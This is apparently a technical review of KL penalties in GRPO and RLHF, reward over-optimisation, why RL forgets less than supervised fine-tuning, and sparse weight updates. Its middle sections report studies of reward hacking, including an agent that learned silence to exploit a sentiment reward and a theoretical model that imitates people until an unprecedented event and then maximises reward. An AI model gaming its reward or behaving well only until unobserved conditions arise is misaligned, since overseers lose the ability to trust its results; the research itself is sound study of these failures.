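The usual KL penalty in GRPO differs from the textbook penalty, KL(π‖π0), in a way that matters for rare successes. The software estimates KL(π‖π0) from sampled tokens, with a formula whose average is correct when the samples come from the current policy. But training follows the gradient of that estimate, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that for samples from the current policy, this is the gradient of KL(π0‖π) instead.

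KL(π0‖π) averages over what the base model writes, so it mainly penalizes the policy for abandoning the base model's common responses. When success is rare in the base model, raising the success rate to μ produces a divergence of about −ln(1 − μ) nats, however rare success was. Balancing this penalty against the reward gives an optimal success rate of about 1 − β, assuming a single choice between success and failure and an undivided advantage. In the example with p = 0.0001 and β = 0.2, the optimum is about 80%, compared with 1.5% under KL(π‖π0). At β = 0.04 the difference nearly disappears, because both penalties give optimal success rates of 96% or more.

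*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's open-weight model, corrects the KL estimator by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the intended KL's gradient. Two GRPO recipes with the same β can therefore limit the policy differently if their estimators differ.

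### Why clipping is not a substitute

PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, and *Learn from the Gap* (2026) says that many recent works have dropped the KL penalty "due to clipping". The penalty compares the current policy with a fixed reference model, usually π0, whereas clipping compares it with the policy that generated the latest batch, so the reference for clipping changes with each batch.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each step but not how far it moves in total, because each batch starts from where the last one ended. Many small increases can therefore make a very rare token common without any of them exceeding the limit. A KL penalty measured from the fixed base model would penalize the final policy for the total distance.

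Some recipes also use a KL term to limit the size of policy updates. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained GRPO from scratch with β = 0.04, but measured the KL from the policy that had generated the current batch. The term was meant to stop the policy drifting away from the data while the algorithm reused each batch several times. Without it, GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards and its error rose during training. This result supports controlling step size, but it isn't evidence for anchoring a model to its base, because these runs had no pretrained model to stay close to.

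### What developers do with β

Several prominent open recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. The objective in *DAPO* (2025) has clipping but no KL term, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in omitting it. According to Dymetman's summary, the argument for this choice is that the penalty is unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning.

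*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, gives a more practical reason for removing the KL penalty. Under GRPO, the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, and the developers did not think the penalty justified the compute needed to keep a copy of the reference model. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, calls removal common practice. It reports that removal allows less restricted updates and did not lead to unstable training or over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward.

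Others keep the penalty or adjust it to the task. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 found that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results for mathematics. Among smaller projects, *APEX-Searcher* (2026) uses β = 0.01 to stop a search agent diverging from its reference model. *ReviewGuard* (2026) uses 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation when training a model to review scientific papers. *DeepTool* (2026) sets β to zero when training a model to reason with tools.

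Experiments that vary β partly support both views. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. Removing the penalty also hardly changes how much a model forgets of its earlier tasks.

For agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, however, *ZeroGUI* (2025) found that an intermediate β worked best. Performance on test tasks fell without the penalty or with β = 0.01, which the paper attributes to the model drifting and overfitting to its current training tasks. Performance also fell at β = 1, where the penalty held back learning.

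A KL penalty can also reduce the harm from RL training without preventing it. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that had to navigate to a target viewpoint succeeded in 24.8% of cases after SFT. GRPO then lowered this to 15.0% with a KL coefficient of β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01.

These results suggest that the penalty's value depends on the task and the reward. They also weaken the argument that a KL penalty limits RL to reweighting the base model's outputs by keeping the policy close to it. Recipes with β = 0 have no such penalty, and at β = 0.01 or 0.04 the optimal policy can still routinely produce successes that are extremely rare under the base model. If these policies do stay close to the base model, the cause must mostly be something else, such as the limits of sampling or a bias in on-policy training.

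### What a small average KL can hide

A small KL on a particular prompt limits how likely training can make a response that the base model rarely gives. If the KL of the whole response is at most 0.5 nats, a response with a base probability of one in a billion cannot rise above about 3%. But developers usually average KL over many prompts, and a small average does not guarantee a small KL on any particular prompt.

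Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the base model except on one prompt in a million, where it always takes an action that the base model takes with probability e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million. Its KL on that prompt is 20 nats, but its average KL is only 0.00002 nats. Someone who measured KL on 100,000 random prompts would miss the exception about 90% of the time. A cap of 0.001 nats on the average would allow fifty such prompts in every million.

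A KL penalty in the objective is stricter than a cap on the average KL, because the penalty on each prompt is subtracted from the reward on that same prompt. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the 20-nat action is 2, which is more than a policy can gain from a reward of 0 or 1. With β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.8, so going from certain failure to certain success would outweigh it. But the reward and the penalty apply only to prompts that appear in training. On other prompts, the policy's behavior depends on how updates from the training prompts generalize.

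A policy can also deviate from the base model in only a small fraction of its responses to a single prompt. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a policy that copies the base model except that, with small probability α, it produces an output whose probability q under the base model is much smaller than α. Its KL is approximately α ln(α/q), which is about 0.013 nats for α = 0.001 and q = e⁻²⁰. So a policy with a small KL can still occasionally do things the base model would almost never do.

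When a developer uses the base model as a stand-in for the people it imitates, a KL penalty may not keep the policy close to those people. Cohen and colleagues point out that the policy and the people can both be close to the base model while the policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite. This happens if the people never take some action, but the base model gives it a small probability because it cannot rule the action out, and the policy does the same.

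### When reward errors defeat the penalty

In RL from human feedback, developers use the penalty mainly because the reward model makes mistakes. They hope that a policy close to the base model will stay where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that this hope can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

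The construction raises the probability of exceeding a very high reward t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose, and when the reward has heavy tails, this shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³, and training raises that probability to 10/t. For t = 1,000, the policy exceeds t once in 100 responses, up from once in a billion, and its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it exceeds t only once in 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by about 15 in both cases, because rewards above t average 1.5t. If the base model's probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

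When the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy's measured reward can therefore grow without limit while its true usefulness stays close to the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that true usefulness instead grows without limit as the penalty is weakened if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit.

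These theorems show that bad policies with a low KL exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using random text for both and text from a Llama chat model for one, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. A search for adversarial inputs with extreme rewards did not reveal the problem either, though it did not cover every possible input. Using the best input found 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL and raise average reward by only about 0.02.

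Independence is the less realistic assumption. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice, high-error responses tend to have features people dislike. This could explain why earlier experiments found that heavy optimisation of a reward model lowers true quality even though the tails look light. For learned rewards, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards flatter regions of the objective, where its derivation suggests the reward model is more accurate. It also finds that resetting the reference model works better than only lowering β.

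Rewards with a fixed maximum remove the heavy-tail problem. In RLVR with rewards of 1 or 0, an action taken one time in 100,000 can add at most 0.00001 to the average reward. But a bounded reward can still be wrong. If a checker accepts a wrong solution that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the base model, the same as a policy that always writes an equally rare correct solution.

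Cohen and colleagues showed a related failure with a bounded reward. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and was also the base policy. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for how positive the student's replies were. They had trouble finding a β that allowed the agent to learn but still constrained it once it found a good strategy, so they set a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

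With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so mutual silence gives a steady reward. The first silent turns used much of the budget, but after several of them the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little KL. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Making the conversation longer with the same total budget lowered the KL per token, but the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent was silent more often.

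Cohen and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns an idealised base model that averages over all computable predictors, giving simpler ones more weight. Some of these predictors imitate people until a certain unprecedented event and then start maximising reward. The training data cannot rule them out, because the event has not happened yet. If the event and the reward are both simple to describe, these predictors keep enough weight for RL to amplify them with only a modest KL divergence from the base model, however long the people behaved well. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system learns this way, and that their experiment supports only part of the argument, namely that RL can move a base model to simple behaviour that people would not show while the KL divergence stays small.

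They propose changing the reference model instead of β. The new model would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible predictor gives it, and would assign the remaining probability to asking a person for help. They know of no practical way to build such a model, but staying close to it would guarantee staying at least as close to the people it imitates.

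## Why RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Training a network on a new task often damages abilities it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, even without a KL penalty. Several research groups take this as a sign that on-policy training itself keeps a model near its base, but they disagree about the cause.

### Forgetting and distance from the base model

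Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give one of the most detailed comparisons of RL and SFT in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For SFT, stronger models wrote the mathematics and chemistry responses. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They also trained OpenVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can, using REINFORCE for RL.

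How much a model forgets depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old tasks. They tested the language model's old abilities on six benchmarks in areas such as common sense, knowledge and programming. They tested the robot's old abilities by having it open and close drawers. With RL, performance on old tasks hardly changed as the new task improved. With SFT, models lost old abilities in reaching similar scores on the new task, and even a small gain in mathematics came with a sharp loss.

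Of the quantities tested, KL(π0‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task, best predicted forgetting regardless of training method. In the language models, a curve fitted to this KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). This is surprising because the measurement uses no prompts from the old tasks.

Training a language model to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output a digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, much as a prompt can have many acceptable responses. They pretrained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still classified the clothes.

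One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any answer with the correct parity. SFT again forgot more than RL. Across all the methods, a single curve related forgetting to KL(π0‖π) with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 for KL(π‖π0) and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved.

In the toy task, the correct policy nearest to the pretrained network can be calculated by taking the network's probabilities for each image, removing the digits of the wrong parity and rescaling the rest. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution forgot less than RL did. SFT on data from an RL-trained network matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. In this setting, forgetting depends on which of the acceptable answers the network learns to give, and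 a supervised method can avoid it with well-chosen labels.

### On-policy data or negative examples

RL differs from SFT in where the training responses come from and in how it treats wrong ones, since GRPO lowers their probability. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

| | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from incorrect responses |
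|---|---|---|
| Current policy writes the responses | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Responses come from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct responses a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct responses sampled from the current model. SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one, both written here by other models. 1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO even though it doesn't learn from incorrect responses, while SimPO, which does, behaved much like SFT. Negative examples therefore can't be what protects old abilities, at least on this task. The on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the base model.

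### The nearest successful policy

Suppose that on some prompt the base model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.3, another correct answer B with probability 0.1, and an error with probability 0.6. If training removes the errors and keeps the ratio of A to B, the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and

KL(π‖π0) = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 nats.

If the developer instead trains the model on B alone until it always gives B, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats. Both policies are always right, but 0.92 nats is the lowest possible divergence for a policy that is always right. This minimum is ln(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate, here 0.4.

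Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient with a 1-or-0 reward converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0) among all those that the model can represent and that always succeed. The proof divides each round of training into two steps. The first discards the wrong responses from the current policy's output, which leaves the nearest distribution that always succeeds. The second fits the policy to that distribution. If nothing restricts the policy and the fit is exact, one round takes the policy in the example to 0.75 and 0.25.

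The theorem is about KL(π‖π0), but the forgetting curve uses KL(π0‖π), which is infinite for a policy that never makes mistakes. This mismatch matters less than it seems because, at any fixed success rate below 100%, both divergences are smallest when the policy keeps the base model's relative probabilities among correct responses and among wrong ones.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes a binary reward. If A earned 1 and B earned 0.9, weighting the samples by reward would leave B in the mixture, and the filtering step would no longer produce an optimal policy. So the theorem applies to RLVR with a pass-or-fail checker, but not to RL from human feedback with a graded score.

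The theorem also restricts the set of possible policies. The main text assumes a convex family, and the appendix assumes an exponential family, such as a softmax whose scores are linear in the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet this condition and may not reach the nearest policy exactly. The appendix also requires every policy in the family to give every response nonzero probability, and the family to include a policy that never errs. These two requirements contradict each other if any response is wrong, so the theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit that training approaches.

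The assumption about convergence fails even in the small example. Real policy gradient takes a short step towards the filtered distribution and then samples again. The theorem still holds for incomplete fits if their shortfalls have a finite sum. With ordinary policy gradient on a softmax with one score each for A, B and error, the sum of the shortfalls is infinite, because the error rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

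The consequence is easy to calculate. Each correct answer's score rises in proportion to its probability, so A's score at first rises three times as fast as B's. When the success rate reaches 99%, A has about 95% of the probability and B about 4%, a ratio of 24 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Further training drives B towards zero. At 99% success this policy is 1.02 nats from the base model, compared with 0.86 for the nearest policy with that success rate and 2.23 for one that gives only B and errors. Policy gradient thus stays much closer than SFT on arbitrary labels might, but it overshoots the nearest solution in favour of whichever correct answer was already the most common. (The natural gradient would keep the ratio at 3 to 1.)

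### A wider comparison

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training tasks were IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). After training a model on one of these tasks, they tested it on the other two, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the responses used for SFT.

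| Model and target task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
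| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

(All figures are percentage points. A negative loss means that the other tasks improved.)

Some of the forgetting after SFT may have been a change in how the model answers more than a loss of skill. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%. A win rate of exactly zero probably means that the model had stopped writing conversational answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also warn that a drop in a benchmark score can reflect a mismatch in format rather than a lost ability.

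The KL penalty did not cause the difference, since GRPO gave similar trade-offs with β = 0.05 and β = 0, except for the Llama models on IFEval. GRPO's advantage estimate did not cause it either. Plain REINFORCE, which doesn't use one, led to similarly little forgetting on most tasks, though it usually learned less.

RL forgets less than SFT, although a common view of the two objectives might lead one to expect the opposite. Let π* be the ideal policy for the target. SFT on responses from π* minimises KL(π*‖π), which penalises the policy for leaving out anything that π* does. RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π*), which penalises the policy only for producing what π* would not. A policy trained with RL can therefore concentrate on part of π* and drop the rest with little penalty.

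Chen and colleagues reproduced both outcomes with one-dimensional bell curves. The ideal policy had one bell for old knowledge, centred at −3, and a smaller one for the new task, centred at 3.5. When the trained policy started as a single bell over the old knowledge, it had to move away from that knowledge to reach the new task. Minimising KL(π*‖π) then removed 0.64 of the overlap with the old bell, and minimising KL(π‖π*) removed 0.70, so the first, SFT-like method caused slightly less forgetting.

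The result reversed when the policy started with two bell curves, one on the old knowledge and a smaller one at 0.5. The RL-like method moved the smaller curve to the new task and left the larger one nearly intact. The SFT-like method stretched the smaller curve and took probability from the larger one, losing 0.12 of the overlap. A language model that already has many distinct kinds of behaviour is presumably more like this policy than one with a single curve. But when Chen and colleagues moved the target farther away, the RL-like method began to forget as well.

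The simulation explains how learning can leave old behaviour intact, but not how RL finds a distant behaviour. Its RL-like method receives the target's log-density at every sample, so even a sample far from the target shows which way to move. With a pass-or-fail reward, the bell curve at 0.5 would almost never have produced a successful sample near 3.5, more than four standard deviations away.

### Fresh responses and stored ones

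Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the model's own responses. In Self-SFT, the initial model writes five responses to each prompt, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model makes two training passes through them. This method caused severe forgetting. After training on MMLU, the Llama 1B model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the choice of target determines how much a model forgets. Self-SFT trains on the initial model's correct responses, which are samples from exactly the always-successful policy nearest to that model. The oracle in ParityMNIST is constructed the same way. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, Self-SFT should therefore move the model no farther than necessary.

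In practice it ended up far from the base model. Chen and colleagues estimated KL(π0‖π) on MMLU at 39.3 for that run and 4.1 for GRPO. This is probably because a few stored texts represent a distribution over long responses very poorly. Repeated training keeps raising the probability of those particular wordings after the model has learned to answer correctly. ParityMNIST has only ten possible labels, so its samples represent the intended distribution much better.

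Fresh responses do not exert this pull because ∇ln π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, as in the derivation of the policy gradient. If everything the current policy writes is correct, the average update from a new batch is zero. If some responses are wrong, the average update comes only from the difference between correct and wrong ones. Once the policy moves away from the model that wrote the stored responses, training on them pulls it back towards their wording, even if its new wording is just as good.

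The responses can come from a slightly earlier version of the model. In Iterative-SFT, the current model generates a new dataset at the start of each epoch. On IFEval and MMLU, Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. Apparently the policy changes little enough within an epoch that the data still limits forgetting. SFT on responses saved during a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Chen and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to later work.

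Their measurements also weaken the case for a link between KL and forgetting. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(π0‖π) and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52 (a linear R² of about 0.27). Training the Llama 1B model on Countdown with GRPO raised the KL to 70.6, yet performance on other tasks rose slightly. Training the Qwen 1.5B model on MMLU with Self-SFT raised the KL to only 3.0, but performance on other tasks fell by 14 points. GRPO still had the smallest KL and the least forgetting on every task for which they report both figures. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL sometimes led to less forgetting.

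### A rival explanation from reward variance

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained an instruction-tuned Qwen vision-language model on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's peak by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, SFT lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%. Removing the KL penalty barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks, but the last three then needed restarts to train successfully.

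GRPO also learned less on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, it finished at 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT. Its stability may come partly from having changed less.

Lai and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the size of the updates. They define the risk of forgetting as how strongly an update moves the model's parameters in directions to which earlier tasks are sensitive. This risk grows with the square of the update's size. SFT gives each response a weight of 1. RL gives it a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward, so the average squared weight is the variance of the reward. For a success rate p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Under the assumptions of their derivation, an RL update therefore has at most about a quarter of the forgetting risk of an SFT update.

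Lai and colleagues write that the mechanism damps updates on uncertain problems, where the reward varies most. But in their formula, the risk of forgetting is greatest on those problems and zero where the model always fails or always succeeds. GRPO, the algorithm they mainly studied, also divides the advantages by their standard deviation. This makes their variance 1 in every group with mixed results, so the supposed protection cancels out.

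Shenfeld and colleagues take this account to credit negative examples, and Chen and colleagues take it to credit the advantage estimate. Neither description is quite accurate, but their experiments are evidence against the account. In 1–0 REINFORCE, the average squared weight is p, the model's success rate, which approaches 1 as the model masters a task, yet the method still preserved old abilities. Plain REINFORCE with a 1-or-0 reward has the same weights and also caused little forgetting.

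The ICML 2026 version of *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* instead credits a "selective update mechanism". In one relevant experiment, Lai and colleagues trained only on problems that the model solved at least once in a few attempts, which left about half the data. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, so choosing solvable problems in advance did not itself protect old abilities.

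SFT also used a learning rate ten times that of RL, which weakens the comparison further because larger steps alone could cause more forgetting.

### Distillation as a test

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either model can generate the training text, so a researcher can switch between on-policy and off-policy data without also switching between SFT and RL.

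*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the case for on-policy data. In its experiment on programming problems, the student model was trained on text it wrote itself, with a version of the same model as its teacher. It balanced learning and forgetting better than a model trained with GRPO. SFT on the teacher's successful responses led to less learning and more forgetting, but this comparison changes the kind of training signal as well as the source of the text.

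A more controlled experiment suggests otherwise. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) distilled stronger models into weaker ones from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, separately varying the source of the text, the direction of the KL between teacher and student, and the learning rate. The learning rate controlled how much the students forgot, and the source of the text was not necessarily central. On-policy text did help students with harder versions of Countdown, but that advantage did not reliably last through later RLVR.

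This is good evidence that on-policy text does not protect a model in every kind of training. It is weaker evidence about RL, because distillation keeps moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's even if everything the student writes is correct. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the average update is zero when the policy is always right.

The learning rate also cannot easily explain all of the earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for the two methods in their language-model experiments. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate of Self-SFT by a factor of ten, the model forgot less but did not reach the same target accuracy, even with more epochs. The distillation result is a stronger objection to Lai and colleagues, who gave SFT the higher learning rate.

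### When RL forgets too

Other work has repeated the basic finding. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* trained Qwen2.5-VL models to solve jigsaw puzzles, a task chosen because it should be absent from pretraining data. The models learned the task faster with SFT than with RL, but they forgot earlier knowledge that RL preserved.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that such tests are too easy. Lai and colleagues used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so it may have seen similar material in pretraining, and jigsaw puzzles are a single narrow task. Luo and colleagues assembled five visual reasoning tasks released in 2025, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, and favoured tasks unfamiliar to the model. Models trained on these tasks in sequence forgot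 catastrophically under both standard RL and SFT. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent this and made new tasks harder to learn.

Luo and colleagues trace the failure to where the penalty measures KL. It uses prompts from the current task, while forgetting happens on prompts from earlier ones. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B √(K/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards and K is the average KL(π_old‖π) over whole responses to that task's prompts. With a reward of 1 or 0, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 percentage points requires K to be at most 0.02 nats per response. A larger K doesn't have to cause any forgetting, because the policy may only have reworded correct answers.

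KL on the new task indicates K only if the two tasks are similar enough that a change on one also appears on the other. This could explain why KL predicted forgetting so well in ParityMNIST, which used one pair of simple image tasks, and less well across the varied tasks of Chen and colleagues. RL's bias towards solutions near the base model on training prompts therefore does not guarantee that the model stays near its base on other prompts.

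### Old skills and new ones

Tests of forgetting measure whether a model keeps its old skills, not whether it has formed new ones. GRPO raised the Llama 8B model's accuracy on Countdown by 60 points while its other scores held steady. RL may have made an existing method more reliable, or it may have taught the model a new method that it uses only on this kind of problem. The scores on other tasks would look the same in both cases.

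Comparisons of the models' internal representations have the same limitation. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how base and trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same paragraphs lie close together in both models, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, so RL had disturbed the processing of ordinary text much less. But they deliberately chose paragraphs unrelated to the training tasks, so the comparison would miss a procedure that runs only when such a task appears.

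The preference for nearby policies does give some reason to expect a model to reuse familiar methods. If a familiar method and a new one earn the same reward, policy gradient favours the familiar one, just as it favoured A over B. But the theorem compares only successful policies, which excludes familiar methods that fail. If they all fail, the nearest successful policy uses the new method, and the same preference favours learning it, provided that sampling ever finds it.

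## What small and sparse weight changes show

KL divergence compares what two models write, but researchers can also compare their weights. After RL, a large share of the stored weights is often exactly the same as before. Much of this similarity comes from the way computers round the weights, and even small weight changes can greatly change what a network does. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that RL only reweights behaviors the base model already had, rather than teaching it new procedures.

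### How many weights stay the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of publicly released models before and after RL. They measured update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged, and counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. In their main comparison, update sparsity was 68.5% to 96.0% after RL and 6% to 15% after SFT. It was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained for more than 8,000 RL steps directly from a pretrained model.

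Not all of these results concern on-policy training. Mukherjee and colleagues use "RL" for several methods that learn from a fixed set of responses, such as DPO, which trains a model to prefer one stored response to another. The sparsest updates came from such methods.

| Model | Method | Who wrote the training responses | Unchanged at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
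| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | Current policy | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO | Current policy | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | Current policy | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Current policy | 86.0% | – |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | Fixed dataset | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | Fixed dataset | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | Fixed dataset | 96.0% | 71.8% |

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance. At 10⁻⁸, which is close to requiring exact equality, the PPO model's share falls from 81% to 52%. Even at the looser tolerance, one model that appears only in the appendix falls below the range's lower end of 68.5%, with 53% of its weights unchanged.

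Mukherjee and colleagues investigated what produces the sparsity. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%. How closely the training responses resembled the model's own mattered much more. SFT on correct responses sampled from the model itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

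The few weights that change are spread across nearly every weight matrix, and the change to each matrix has on average more than 99% of the highest possible rank. The rank of a change is the number of independent input patterns to which it alters the network's response. High rank is weak evidence of a complicated change, because scattering small random numbers over a matrix also nearly always produces full rank.

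To test whether the unchanged weights had mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues froze every weight that the first run had not changed and retrained the base model with the same data and settings. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an on-policy method that also scores intermediate steps. The second models scored slightly higher on average than the first, at 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME. The two models had matching values for 94.0% of their weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME.

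Part of that match is automatic, because both runs leave the frozen weights at their starting values. Mukherjee and colleagues add that every weight matches at a tolerance of 0.0001. But they used a learning rate of 0.0000005, at which most weights would probably move by less than 0.0001 during the run, so the untrained model might nearly pass the same test. The experiment does show that the frozen weights didn't need to change. The subnetwork is still large in absolute terms, since the 19% of weights that DPO changed in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model come to about 1.5 billion.

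### What bfloat16 hides

Developers usually run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. It has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the spacing from 0.5 to 1 is about 0.0039. Rounding may therefore erase a change of less than about 0.002 to a stored weight in that range. For a weight near 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00003.

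A single RL step usually changes a weight by far less than these thresholds. *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes a system for running RL on computers in different places, reports that most of Qwen3-8B's weights have a size between 0.001 and 0.1, and that most changes in one step are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Only 1.27% of the weights that changed in 32-bit precision (float32) also changed in bfloat16. Even at 0.000001 per step, a weight near 0.01 has to move in the same direction for about thirty steps before its bfloat16 value changes.

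Whether small updates add up depends on how the training software stores the weights. The software usually keeps a float32 copy for the updates and converts it to bfloat16 to run the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small updates accumulate in the float32 copy and eventually show up in the bfloat16 weights. If the software keeps only bfloat16 weights, it loses any update too small to change a weight after rounding. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), this kind of training needs a higher learning rate to make up for the lost updates.

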